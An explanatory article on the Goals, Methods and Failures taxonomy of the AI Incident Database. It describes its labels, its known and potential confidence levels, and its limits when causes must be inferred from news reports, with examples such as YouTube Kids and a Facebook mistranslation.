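# The Goals, Methods and Failures Taxonomy of the AI Incident Database

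## The AI Incident Database and the problem of unknown causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy labels the likely technical causes of harms in which artificial intelligence systems have played a part. Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative introduced it in a November 2022 preprint, *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*. They built it for the AI Incident Database (AIID), the Collaborative's public collection of such harms and some near harms. Someone labelling an incident records what the system was for, how its developers built it and what went wrong technically. Most of the evidence has to come from news articles whose writers never saw inside the system, and much of GMF's design is meant to work around this lack of information.

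### What the database collects

McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) beginning the work in late 2018 and modeling it on industries that systematically record their own failures, such as aviation and nuclear power. It started as a spreadsheet. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and govern jointly with civil society groups, opened the database to the public in November 2020 with a little over 1,000 documents. By May 2026 it held 6,173, the figure in the title of McGregor's talk at the US standards agency NIST, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Anyone can submit a document, and human editors review each submission. The entries include a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian, a trading algorithm that set off a market "flash crash" and a face recognition system that led police to arrest an innocent person.

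A report in the database is a published document, usually a news article. An incident is the event itself, which has its own number and can have many reports. At launch, incident 3 had 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, gave several reasons for collecting more than one account. People disagreed about how much technology or human error explained the Boeing crashes, for instance, and readers should be able to see both views. The number of reports is also a rough measure of public interest, and more text means more words that a search might match. When Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) downloaded the database in March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights*, it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, about five reports per incident, with a range of 1 to 58.

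If a later document concerns the same event as an existing incident, editors attach it to that incident instead of creating a new one. The editors' handbook, Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), gives the example of a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance. If a local newspaper covers the obstruction and a regulator issues a notice of investigation months later, editors add the notice to the original incident.

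The same guide defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment "where an AI system is implicated". The editors do not decide whether the allegation is true. They judge whether a system is "implicated" with a but-for test, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the main cause, and passing the test does not establish a technical defect. For example, a swindler's deepfake passes even if the software worked as its makers intended.

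An event is a near harm only if the system helped to start a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm, and something outside the system broke the chain. If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count a near harm. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because the built-in safeguard worked. A hazard that has not yet led to any such event, such as a theoretical attack on a type of model demonstrated in a paper, goes into a separate category called "issues".

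Other organisations define incidents differently. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. McGregor explains that the AIID chose the word "incident" because "accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" all leave out harm that somebody intended. This choice made the database broad, but it also means that some incidents will contain no technical failure for a coding scheme to classify.

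### Why the causes stay unknown

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a lighter kind of entry, the "variant", for an event that repeats a known incident. The new event must involve the same system, similar harms and the same causative factors. The last condition is hard to check. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) observes that news reports of crashes involving one make of car with automated driving often contain no technical detail that would distinguish one crash from another.

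Aviation, the AIID's main model, is much better placed to establish causes. The US accident database that inspired the AIID combines flight log data with the findings of expert investigators, who examine both the machinery and the people. McGregor credits this practice with part of the fall in air deaths, which dropped 81-fold per passenger mile between 1970 and 2019. AI incident reporting is voluntary, and aviation reporting is partly voluntary too. US operators must always report accidents, meaning events with death, injury or substantial damage, but McGregor and colleagues note that reporting lesser incidents is voluntary unless an authority demands it. The investigators probably matter more than the reporting duty, because they have the legal access and technical training to find out what happened, and the AIID has nobody in that role.

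In Incident 72, a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated the phrase into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. Pittaras and McGregor reproduce several passages from the press coverage, which is what the database's editors have to work with. One mentions that Facebook had recently announced a move to neural machine translation and names the types of neural network involved. Another points out that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate by software. A specialist who reads these details will suspect that the system had been trained on too little text in the man's dialect. But none of the passages explains why the software got this particular phrase wrong, which only Facebook's engineers could have investigated.

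Several researchers have criticized the database as a whole because media reports generally lack the detail a developer would need to avoid repeating a mistake. Richards and colleagues, who review this criticism, accept it and instead use the reports to study how companies, victims and lawmakers react. They mention one exception, a 2022 study by Carl Macrae that identified twenty-four detailed sources of risk from public documents about the first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car. Because it was a transport accident, regulators had investigated it and published their findings. Public documents can therefore support a deep analysis of causes when an investigator has written some of them, which is not the case for most AI incidents.

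The AIID has tried asking companies about their incidents. Since early 2023, its editors have tagged "responses", public statements in which a developer or deployer acknowledges an incident. Richards and colleagues found responses for only 48 of the 962 incidents, and a response doesn't have to explain anything.

A legal duty to report incidents would help, but Paeth and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. They separate facts that are merely unavailable to outsiders from facts that nobody can recover. Mandatory reporting would reduce the first problem, but regulators would still face the second, as volunteers do. A customer may have modified the system or connected it to others, so that its original developer does not know the configuration that failed. Logs may never have existed, or someone may have destroyed them. Calling the system the cause also requires a claim about what would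 have happened without it, which no log records.

### Several taxonomies on one incident

The AIID's editors therefore do not diagnose technical causes. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers that an incident's title summarises what the sources support and is not a finding of technical causation. Contributors do this diagnosis, like most other analysis, in what the database calls taxonomies. Each taxonomy is a layer of classifications that a person or group adds to the incidents and takes responsibility for, and several taxonomies can cover the same incident. The contributors may be outsiders, such as a university research centre, or people from the Collaborative itself, as with GMF.

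This arrangement came out of disagreement within the Partnership on AI. McGregor recalls that in 2018 one of its working groups discussed endorsing a Google dataset and competition meant to reduce bias in image classifiers, but could not because members disputed whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. An organisation so divided was unlikely to agree on one vocabulary for everything that goes wrong with AI, so McGregor gave each group its own set of tags, and users can filter incidents by any of them. The precedent was the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list in computer security, which assigns numbers to known software flaws and leaves others to add severity scores and further analysis.

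The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes two sets of classifications besides GMF. The first comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Its AI Harm Taxonomy records the kind of harm and who suffered it, and separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Two CSET annotators classify each incident independently, according to the database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page.

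The other set comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks compiled from earlier lists. Its Domain Taxonomy sorts incidents into seven areas of risk, such as misinformation or privacy. Its Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. A language model assigned these labels to the AIID's incidents through a tool described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025).

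The name "Causal Taxonomy" can mislead, because its labels identify who or what caused the harm but not the mechanism. The Domain Taxonomy comes closer with a subcategory for "lack of capability or robustness", which covers 253 incidents on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, but that label still only records that a system performed badly. For the mistranslated greeting, a CSET coder would look for the harm the man suffered when the police arrested him. An MIT coder would assign the event to an area of risk and attribute it to the software or to a person. A GMF coder has to ask why a translation system would turn "good morning" into "attack them".

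### How GMF came about

When Pittaras and McGregor wrote their preprint, the AI Incident Database had no taxonomy dedicated to technical causes. Its roadmap lists a "Technical Failure Taxonomy" as a potential future project. The database did have the first edition of CSET's harm taxonomy, which McGregor had announced in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021). It had fields for details such as the severity of the harm, the level of intent and the party responsible for the system. Pittaras and McGregor called it rich but found its list of causative factors short and general ("robustness failure" is their example), because CSET had designed it to describe incidents and their real-world effects.

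GMF's two authors found other shortcomings in earlier work outside the database. One well-known timeline of AI failures had fewer than twenty entries and did not analyse any of them. A review of the underlying causes of AI failures linked causes to real cases, but mostly at a conceptual level, with little technical grounding and no record of what each system was for or how it worked. A taxonomy of risks from language models was thorough, but it covered only language models and classified harms more than causes. The two authors also objected that existing taxonomies rarely work when information is incomplete or uncertain, as it is for the vast majority of reported AI incidents. This practical objection seems to have shaped GMF more than the others.

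The GMF taxonomy relies on the fact that outsiders can learn some things about an incident more easily than others. A news article nearly always reveals what a system was for. Outsiders can often find out or infer how it worked, since systems that do the same job tend to use similar techniques. The technical cause is the hardest to know, but an expert who knows the system's purpose and techniques, and who can look up similar incidents that others have already coded, can make an informed judgement. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page describes the intended users as developers, deployers and auditors who want to learn which failures have occurred with a given task or technique.

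Pittaras and McGregor published the GMF taxonomy at SafeAI 2023, a workshop in Washington on 13 and 14 February 2023 alongside the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They presented it as early work, tried out on a first batch of incidents. Incidents continued to be coded afterwards, and Paeth and colleagues counted 188 with GMF labels in 2024. But Richards and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no incidents carried speculative labels from experts.

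The scheme has three sets of labels. A goal label names the task the deployed system performed, such as face recognition. A method label, which the database files under "AI Technology", names a technique in the system, such as a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A failure label, filed under "AI Technical Failure", names a technical cause of the harm, such as distributional bias, which is roughly a skew in what the system learned from its data. The coder gives each label a confidence modifier, which is "known" if the label almost certainly applies and "potential" if it probably does. The coder can also attach snippets, which are passages from the reports that support the label, and a discussion comment explaining the choice. Pittaras and McGregor did not fix the list of labels in advance, so coders could add new ones as the incidents required.

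## The labels for goals, methods and failure causes

Pittaras and McGregor left the list of labels open, so GMF's vocabulary consists of the labels its coders have created so far. They intended each label to have a description of up to about 30 words giving its exact meaning. The AI Incident Database's GMF page defines the fields, such as "Known AI Goal", but not the individual labels. Readers have to take the labels in their ordinary technical sense, which works well for "Transformer" but much less well for "Unsafe Exposure or Access".

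### Goal labels

Goal labels record the job that the deployed system did. Pittaras and McGregor say they cover "high-level goals, objectives and primary use cases". This job can differ from the aims of the people who run the system. In November 2018, for example, a traffic camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo filmed a bus advertisement showing the face of Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large air-conditioner maker. The system matched the face to her name, and a public screen displayed her as a jaywalker. The police presumably wanted to discourage jaywalking, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 36* page lists the goal as "Face Recognition".

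That label means matching a face in an image to a particular person. "Autonomous Driving", the most common goal label, applies to systems that control a vehicle in traffic. Other goal labels include "Translation", "Code Generation" and "Image Tagging", which means attaching descriptive words to pictures. "Chatbot" applies to systems that converse with people, such as Microsoft's Tay. The company withdrew Tay within 24 hours of its release in March 2016 because it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic tweets, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6* page. Unlike the other labels here, "Chatbot" names a type of product more than a task. People now ask chatbots to translate, write code and give medical advice, so the label gives little idea of what a system was doing when it failed.

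"Content Recommendation" means choosing items, such as videos or products, that a particular user will probably want. "Automated Content Curation" seems to mean selecting and arranging material for an audience, and perhaps removing some of it. A video site's home page arguably does both, so an annotator could reasonably use either label or both.

Pittaras and McGregor expect developers and safety engineers to use the goal labels to find earlier systems that did the same job as theirs. Suppose a company is about to sell a face recognition system to the police. Its engineers can filter the database for that goal and see which techniques the earlier systems used and which technical causes of failure the coders suspected. The goal is a convenient place to start because the engineers don't need to know in advance what might go wrong.

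### Method labels

A method label describes how the developers built the system, such as the type of learning model they used or the way they represented data. According to the GMF page, these labels are for developers and auditors who want to know which failures a technical approach might cause, so that they can correct or avoid them.

Several of the labels name a type of model:

- A "Convolutional Neural Network" is a neural network, meaning a model made of many simple connected units, that suits images particularly well. It passes small pattern detectors over every part of a picture, and its later layers combine simple patterns such as edges into larger shapes.
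- A "Transformer" handles a sequence, such as a sentence, by calculating how much each element should draw on each of the others. In "the trophy didn't fit in the case because it was too big", this helps the model connect "it" with "trophy".
- "Regression" fits a formula that predicts a quantity from a set of inputs, for example the likelihood that a borrower will default given income and debts.

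"Collaborative Filtering" is a recommendation technique that finds users whose past choices resemble yours and suggests what they liked. It doesn't need any information about the items. "Conditional Logic" means explicit if-then rules, which a programmer can write by hand. A system built entirely from such rules learns nothing from data, so GMF can also use this label to describe automated systems that many people would hesitate to call AI.

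"Distributional Learning" is harder to interpret. In linguistics, a word's distribution is the set of contexts in which it occurs, so the label probably refers to learning what words mean from the words around them. Pittaras and McGregor apply it to the Facebook system that mistranslated "good morning", which fits this reading.

The most common "known" method labels name tasks. "Visual Object Detection" means finding and naming the objects in an image. "Image Segmentation" means dividing an image into regions, such as marking which pixels belong to the road, and "Face Detection" means finding where a face is without identifying the person. A convolutional neural network can perform each of these tasks, so the same component of a self-driving car can be labelled "Visual Object Detection" for what it does and "Convolutional Neural Network" for how it is built.

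Recording both tasks, such as object detection, and models, such as convolutional networks, is reasonable because an outsider can often tell that a car must detect objects without knowing which model it uses. But this means the method labels aren't a list of competing techniques. If object detection appears on more incidents than convolutional networks do, that doesn't show which technique fails more often.

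Whether an operation is a method or a goal depends on its role in the larger product. A face recognition system has to find a face before matching it to a person, so face detection is a method there. In a camera that only puts a box around each face, face detection would be the goal.

The coding of the Ningbo incident shows how easily annotators can mix up the three sets of labels. In the comment field for the goal label, the annotator wrote that the face detection stage had not picked up the context of "not a living human". This is a plausible and useful account of what went wrong, but it gives a failure cause, based on an observation about method, in a field meant for explaining the system's purpose.

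### Failure labels

Pittaras and McGregor use failure labels to name technical causes, which may lie in a system's design, engineering, specifications or construction. A wrong specification would therefore count as a technical cause even if the program followed it correctly. The AI Incident Database's list of taxonomies describes GMF more broadly, as covering "technological and process factors".

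The failure labels are mainly useful to people who want to know where a particular type of fault occurs. For example, a researcher studying distributional bias could collect the incidents with that label, look for patterns in the tasks and techniques, and use them to develop and test remedies.

Some of the labels concern data. "Limited Dataset" means that the developers had too few examples, either overall or of some important kind. "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture" presumably means that the examples lacked a piece of information the system needed. A program that estimates house prices without a record of the houses' condition has this problem, and adding more houses to its data would not fix it. "Distributional Bias" is the skew that results when training examples represent some groups or situations much better than others. A face recognition system that learned mostly from pictures of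 light-skinned people tends to make more mistakes with other people.

Written definitions would help even with a standard term such as "Concept Drift". In machine learning it usually means that the relation between the inputs and the right answer has changed since training. For example, a lender's model might be trained on data from a period of growth and then used in a recession, when people with the same incomes and debts default more often. The *Performance* page of the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), an open-source collection of weaknesses in AI systems, instead defines concept drift as a change in the distribution of outputs or labels. By that definition a rise in defaults would count even if the lender had only begun to attract riskier applicants, whom the old model might still judge correctly. AVID calls a change in the inputs "data drift", so under its definitions the lender with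 riskier applicants has both kinds of drift, while under the usual ones it has only data drift. A GMF coder who applies the label "Concept Drift" could be using either definition.

"Underfitting" and "Generalization Failure" describe the trained model. An underfitted model has not captured the pattern even in its training examples, perhaps because it is too simple or because its developers stopped training too early. A model that fails to generalize may do very well on those examples but badly on new cases. Developers can tell the two apart by checking the model's score on the training data, but journalists almost never have this score, and from the outside both kinds of model give wrong answers.

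Three other common labels have more to do with the product and how people use it:

- "Lack of Transparency" means that people cannot see how or why the system reaches its results.
- "Unsafe Exposure or Access" suggests that a company let people use a system, or let a system reach people, without enough protection. The name leaves open who is in danger. It could apply to a company that exposes children to a harmful chatbot, and equally to one that leaves its chatbot open to manipulation by strangers.
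- "Misinformation Generation Hazard" means that the system can produce false material that people may believe.

### How general a label should be

Pittaras and McGregor wanted labels to name general categories, so they prefer "Clustering", for example, to "K-Means Clustering". Clustering means sorting items into groups by similarity, and k-means is one algorithm for doing it. They favour general labels because these apply to more incidents. General labels also suit the evidence, because a news article might reveal that a company grouped its customers by similarity but would hardly ever name the algorithm.

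Some labels do not follow this rule. Pittaras and McGregor use "Neural Network" in their worked example of the mistranslated greeting, but the database also has "Convolutional Neural Network" and "Transformer", which are kinds of neural network, just as k-means is a kind of clustering. The narrower labels are still useful because the two types have different uses and "Neural Network" alone would cover a large share of recent AI. But a search for "Neural Network" will miss incidents that carry only a narrower label.

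The names should also be short, typically one to three words. Most are, though "Incomplete Data Attribute Capture" and "Unsafe Exposure or Access" have four. Short names are easy to scan in a list of filters, but much of their meaning depends on the 30-word descriptions, which are missing.

An incident can have several labels from each set, because some systems do more than one job, others combine several models, and failures can have more than one cause. For example, Pittaras and McGregor mention a system that produces bad results because of "Distributional Bias", which its developers cannot properly diagnose or fix because of "Lack of Transparency". Coders gave the first 41 incidents an average of 1.2 goal labels, 2.4 method labels and 3.8 failure labels.

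The fourth reason they give is uncertainty. A coder who cannot decide between two explanations may record both as "potential". Two failure labels on one incident can therefore mean that both faults contributed, or that one of them probably did and the coder doesn't know which. A reader would need the coder's comments to tell these cases apart.

### What open tagging gains and costs

Pittaras and McGregor call the practice of adding labels during coding "open tagging". They hoped the labels would develop over time to reflect a consensus among AI safety researchers.

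The first edition of CSET's harm taxonomy took the opposite approach to causes. Its coders chose from three types of failure, each defined on the incident page. "Specification" means that the system's behaviour did not match what its designer or operator intended. "Robustness" means that it behaved unsafely because of its surroundings or inputs, and "assurance" means that nobody could adequately monitor or control it while it ran. For the Ningbo camera, the coder chose "robustness". With a closed list like this, coders assess every incident against the same options, so the absence of a type is informative, and a newcomer can learn the list in a few minutes. But "robustness" would also cover a self-driving car that cannot cope with snow, and an engineer trying to fix either system would learn very little from the category.

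Open tagging lets coders be as specific as the incidents require and add new labels as the technology changes. The GMF preprint appeared in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a closed list from that time could easily have omitted faults that became prominent with chatbots. Because the labels come from real incidents, coders also avoid adding theoretical categories that nobody uses.

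Pittaras and McGregor report that a coder needed 20 to 30 minutes for an incident that required new labels, and about 3 to 5 minutes when suitable labels already existed. They expected the average to fall as the vocabulary grew, which is probably right. But because reusing labels is faster, coders have a reason to settle for an existing label that fits fairly well, so the earliest incidents may have too much influence on the vocabulary.

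Open lists also tend to collect overlapping names. The worked example in the 2023 paper uses the failure label "Limited Training Data", while the GMF page has "Limited Dataset". The paper's "Transformer Neural Network" is "Transformer" on the page. Someone may have renamed the labels everywhere, which would do no harm. But if both versions are ever in use at once, a search for one will miss the incidents filed under the other. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from outside the project, adds another variant, "insufficient training data", in its summary of GMF's failure causes.

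Because coders can create labels as they work, the labels an incident receives depend partly on when it was coded. Suppose a coder creates "Concept Drift" while working on the hundredth incident. The previous ninety-nine will not have the label, though some of them may have involved the same fault. A missing label can therefore mean that a coder considered it and rejected it, or that it did not yet exist. Anyone who plots the label over time could mistake the growth of the vocabulary for a change in how AI systems fail. To prevent this, someone would have to recheck the earlier incidents whenever a new label appeared. Pittaras and McGregor allow coders to modify labels and expect later, corrected versions of the data, but their workflow does not include this step.

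They planned to arrange the labels in a hierarchy once more incidents had been coded. At the time of the paper, the list was flat, with no label above or below any other. With a hierarchy, a search for "Neural Network" could also return convolutional networks and transformers. Publishing the short definitions would be easier and would help with more of these problems. Under the AI Incident Database's policy, taxonomies should have both clear definitions and categories specific enough to apply clearly to its incidents.

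### Different kinds of failure in one list

A hierarchy would also have to accommodate failure labels that name different kinds of things. "Underfitting" is a condition of the model, "Limited Dataset" describes the data the developers worked with, and "Unsafe Exposure or Access" describes how they released the product. "Misinformation Generation Hazard" names a bad result the system might produce, but not its cause.

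AVID is a useful comparison because it sorts similar terms under headings. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce its scheme, whose three main domains are security, ethics and performance. The table pairs nine GMF failure labels with the nearest AVID terms. The matches are approximate, and those for "Underfitting" and "Unsafe Exposure or Access" are loose. One of the AVID terms includes "API", which means an interface through which other programs use a system.

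| GMF failure label | What it names | Nearest AVID term | AVID domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Dataset | A property of the data | Insufficient training data | Security |
| Incomplete Data Attribute Capture | A property of the data | Data quality issues | Performance |
| Distributional Bias | A property of the data or of the model that learned from it | Bias/discrimination | Ethics |
| Concept Drift | A change in the world after training | Concept drift | Performance |
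| Underfitting | A condition of the model | Accuracy | Performance |
| Generalization Failure | A pattern in the model's errors | Out-of-distribution generalization | Performance |
| Lack of Transparency | A weakness of the product | Explainability | Ethics |
| Unsafe Exposure or Access | A weakness of the product or its release | Over-permissive API | Security |
| Misinformation Generation Hazard | An outcome | Generative misinformation | Ethics |

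AVID's headings make terms easier to find, but some are still hard to find. AVID puts "insufficient training data" under security because it treats the lack of data as a weakness that lets someone get past a model's defences, and it puts "data quality issues" in a different domain. A developer whose system failed because of poor data, with no attacker involved, might never think to look under security.

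The mixture matters most when several labels describe one fault, as with the mistranslated greeting. The Verge's *Facebook apologizes after wrong translation sees Palestinian man arrested* (2017) reports that the man, a construction worker, posted a photo of himself leaning against a bulldozer, with a one-word caption that transliterates as "yusbihuhum". Facebook translated this into English as "hurt them", and the police suspected that he was planning to use the bulldozer in an attack. A Facebook engineering manager apologised and said that the translation systems had "made an error", but did not explain the error.

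Pittaras and McGregor give the incident two failure labels, "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias". If both are correct, the system had too little text in the man's dialect, which is the limited training data. It would then have learned mainly from other kinds of Arabic, which is the distributional bias, and its translation of his caption would have reflected them. A coder could reasonably add "Generalization Failure" for the resulting mistranslation. All three labels would be correct, and all three would stem from the same shortage of text.

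One can test whether two failure labels describe separate faults by asking whether repairing one would also repair the other. If Facebook had collected enough text in the dialect and trained the system on it, the skew would probably have disappeared along with the shortage. The biased system that nobody can diagnose has two faults, because fixing either its bias or its lack of transparency would leave the other in place. The database displays both pairs of labels in the same way, so counting failure labels does not give the number of independent faults.

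"Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias" still describe different faults. A company can have plenty of text in every dialect and end up with a skewed system, for example by giving too much weight to formal writing during training. A small dataset can also be balanced. Merging the labels would lose these cases. It would be better to record where each label belongs in the chain and to note when the coder believes one fault led to another. Coders can now do this only in the free-text comments.

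AVID's second way of sorting, its lifecycle view, comes close to this. It assigns each risk to one of six stages of development, from understanding the business problem, through preparing the data and building the model, to deployment. It would put GMF's "Limited Dataset" early, "Underfitting" in the middle and "Unsafe Exposure or Access" at the end. But coders would have to agree on whether the stage means when a fault arose or when it showed. Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce an AVID entry about a language model that classifies text as positive or negative. It rated the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" differently depending on the country. The model most likely picked up this bias from its training data, yet the entry lists the stage as deployment.

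## Known and potential labels, and the evidence attached to them

GMF stores known and potential labels separately, each with its own snippets and discussion comments, because a label such as "Distributional Bias" is not much use to readers who don't know how sure the coder was, or why. Across the three sets of labels, each incident has 18 fields. The table lists their names from the AI Incident Database's GMF page.

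| Set and confidence | Labels | Snippets | Discussion comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, known | Known AI Goal | Known AI Goal Snippets | Known AI Goal Classification Discussion |
| Goal, potential | Potential AI Goal | Potential AI Goal Snippets | Potential AI Goal Classification Discussion |
| Method, known | Known AI Technology | Known AI Technology Snippets | Known AI Technology Classification Discussion |
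| Method, potential | Potential AI Technology | Potential AI Technology Snippets | Potential AI Technology Classification Discussion |
| Failure, known | Known AI Technical Failure | Snippets | Known AI Technical Failure Classification Discussion |
| Failure, potential | Potential AI Technical Failure | Potential AI Technical Failure Snippets | Potential AI Technical Failure Classification Discussion |

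The field named just "Snippets" holds the evidence for known failures, which is probably what readers most want to check. The short name is presumably a mistake, and a newcomer could take the field for a general collection of passages about the incident. The page marks only the six label fields as searchable, so a user can filter for incidents with "Concept Drift" as a known failure but has to open each one to find out why the coder chose that label.

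### The record for YouTube Kids

The database's first incident concerns YouTube Kids, Google's video app for children. Between 2015 and 2018, parents and journalists repeatedly found videos on the app that contained violence, sex or conspiracy theories. Many imitated popular cartoons such as *Peppa Pig*. An older test copy of the incident's page, *Incident 1*, lists the following GMF labels, which coders may have changed since.

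| Set | Known | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Content Recommendation, Content Search, Hate Speech Detection, NSFW Content Detection | (none) |
| Methods | Content-based Filtering, Collaborative Filtering | Classification, Ensemble Aggregation, Distributional Learning |
| Failures | Tuning Issues, Lack of Adversarial Robustness, Adversarial Data | Concept Drift, Generalization Failure, Misconfigured Aggregation, Distributional Bias, Misaligned Objective |

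Seventeen labels is more than twice the average of about seven for the first 41 coded incidents. "NSFW" is short for "not safe for work", a common tag for sexual or violent material. "Content-based Filtering" recommends items that resemble what the user has already chosen, and "Ensemble Aggregation" combines the outputs of several models.

The failure label "Adversarial Data" usually means material designed to fool a system, and a system that lacks adversarial robustness is easily fooled by it. "Misconfigured Aggregation" is presumably a fault in how the system combined its models. "Misaligned Objective" suggests that the system pursued a measurable target, such as viewing time, that differed from what its developers wanted.

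All four goals are known, while five of the eight failures are only potential, as GMF's designers would expect.

### What "known" and "potential" mean

The AI Incident Database's GMF page defines "known" and "potential" separately for goals, methods and failures. A known goal is one that the system "almost certainly" pursued, and a known method is almost certainly part of how the system works. A known failure almost certainly "contributes to the AI system failure referenced in the incident". The definitions of potential labels are nearly identical, but they replace "almost certainly" with "probably".

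Pittaras and McGregor use different words in their paper. They describe "known" as near-certain, which is much the same, but "potential" as an "above-average" degree of certainty. "Probably" normally means more likely than not, while "above-average" is less clear because the paper doesn't say what the average is taken over. If a coder thinks of ten possible causes and gives one a 40% chance and the others much less, that cause is well above the average for the ten. It could therefore count as potential under the paper's wording, but it is not probable. Elsewhere in the paper, they contrast high-certainty labels with "speculative" ones, a word that sounds weaker still.

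The difference matters when a coder cannot decide between two explanations and only one can be true. The two cannot both be more likely than not, so a coder who records both as potential must be using the looser meaning. The wording on the GMF page seems preferable because it implies that more than half of all potential labels should turn out to be correct, which someone could test, at least in principle.

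In the paper, a label also needs only to be "relevant to the incident", while on the GMF page the fault must have contributed to the system's failure. Under the page's definition, a coder who marks a failure as known is therefore claiming both that the system had the fault and that the fault helped cause the system's failure. The definition doesn't cover the harm, but the page describes failure causes as reasons for a failure that "results in the observed harm", so the coder is normally also claiming that the failure led to the harm.

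A system can have a defect that does not cause the harm in an incident, as may have happened at Tesla. The company fell about 500 cars short of its weekly target of 2,500 Model 3s, and borrowed workers from Panasonic to help assemble batteries by hand. According to press coverage on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 30* page, Elon Musk admitted that the factory had used a complex network of conveyor belts that did not work. But an annotator for CSET's harm taxonomy concluded that the delay and the financial loss could not be linked to the robots' performance, and blamed managers for misallocating resources. If the annotator was right, the defects did not cause the harm. A GMF coder who agreed should leave out the failure label, however well the reports document the defects.

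A label is correct only if the fault existed and contributed to the incident, so the label is less certain than either claim. A coder who is 95% sure that a fault existed, and 95% sure that it contributed if it did exist, should be only about 90% sure of the label. The drop in certainty is larger for potential labels. For example, "Misconfigured Aggregation" can only be right for YouTube Kids if the system combined several models, and the coders listed "Ensemble Aggregation" as only potential. If there was a 70% chance that the system combined models, and a 70% chance that a faulty combination then contributed, the label has a 49% chance of being correct, which is just short of "probably" even though each step is fairly likely.

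### The evidence that should decide between them

Pittaras and McGregor want coders to choose between "known" and "potential" based on everything they have gathered, including the selected passages, technical terms and ambiguities in the reports, earlier incidents, their own training and the knowledge of the wider technical community. They leave the final judgement to the coder and do not require any report to state the cause.

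"Known" and "potential" therefore show how sure the coder is, not whether the coder read the cause or inferred it. A coder can be almost certain of something that no article mentions, such as that a self-driving car has software for detecting objects. A newspaper may also confidently give a cause that an expert finds implausible. The AI Incident Database's GMF page blurs this distinction somewhat by contrasting what is "known or observed" with what is "potential or likely", since a fault can be labelled "known" even if nobody observed it.

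"Tuning Issues", one of the known failures for YouTube Kids, was probably an inference of this kind. Outsiders are unlikely to have seen the settings of YouTube's filter, but they could reason that a filter that blocks most disturbing videos would have blocked more on a stricter setting. That is almost certainly true, but it would be true of nearly any filter that let something through, so a label can deserve to be "known" and still give an engineer little information.

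Even a well-supported "known" label depends on accurate reports. Atherton and McGregor note that the database's editors do not rule on every factual claim, so if an article misdescribes the system, a coder may be almost certain of a label that is wrong.

### What two levels cannot record

Neither the GMF page nor the paper gives percentages. If "almost certainly" starts at around 95%, "potential" covers everything from just over 50% up to that point. Suppose twenty incidents have "Concept Drift" as a potential failure. If the coders were typically 55% sure, about eleven of the labels should be correct, compared with about seventeen if they were 85% sure. A company deciding whether to pay for drift monitoring would want to know which is the case, but couldn't tell from the labels.

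At least by the GMF page's definition, anything less than 50% likely gets no label, which can exclude the best available explanation. If there are five possible causes and the most likely has a 40% chance, a strict coder would leave the failure fields empty, even though an investigator would want to know where to look first.

The two levels also give coders no way to mark a cause as ruled out. In the Tesla case, the CSET annotator used a notes field to explain why the robots were not to blame. A GMF coder who reached that conclusion could mention it in a discussion comment, but those fields are meant for justifying the labels the coder chose, and users cannot search them.

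GMF also gives coders no way to mark a question as examined but unanswered. CSET's first taxonomy could record this. Its entry for the type of failure at YouTube Kids, on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1* page, is "Unknown/unclear". GMF's coders listed eight technical causes for the same incident, three of them as known. They may have had more technical expertise or been more willing to infer. A reader who sees "Unknown/unclear" knows that someone considered the question and could not answer it. An empty GMF failure field could mean the same, but it could also mean that nobody tried, or that the coder thought nothing technical had failed.

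Paeth and colleagues point out that the systems involved in a long incident may change, and new versions can bring new methods and new sources of failure. The YouTube Kids incident lasted about three years, during which the company announced changes to its protections. A fault could have been almost certain in 2015 and gone by 2018, but the 18 fields do not include a date for each label.

This makes a missing label even more ambiguous. The coder may have rejected the cause, worked before the label existed, thought the cause possible but not probable, or never thought of it. Suppose 30 of 200 coded incidents have "Concept Drift" as a known failure. The count shows that coders were almost certain of it in 30 incidents, but not that the other 170 were free of it or that concept drift causes 15% of failures.

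Comparing how often different labels appear is risky for the same reason. An outsider can often see that a company has not explained its system's decisions, so "Lack of Transparency" is easy to notice. "Underfitting" usually requires information about training that only the developer has. If "Lack of Transparency" appears more often, that may be because it is easier to spot. The same caution applies to Risk Checklists, a database feature that, according to Paeth and colleagues, uses GMF to retrieve incidents that illustrate a system's risks. If a developer finds no incidents for a particular fault, the fault may still be common.

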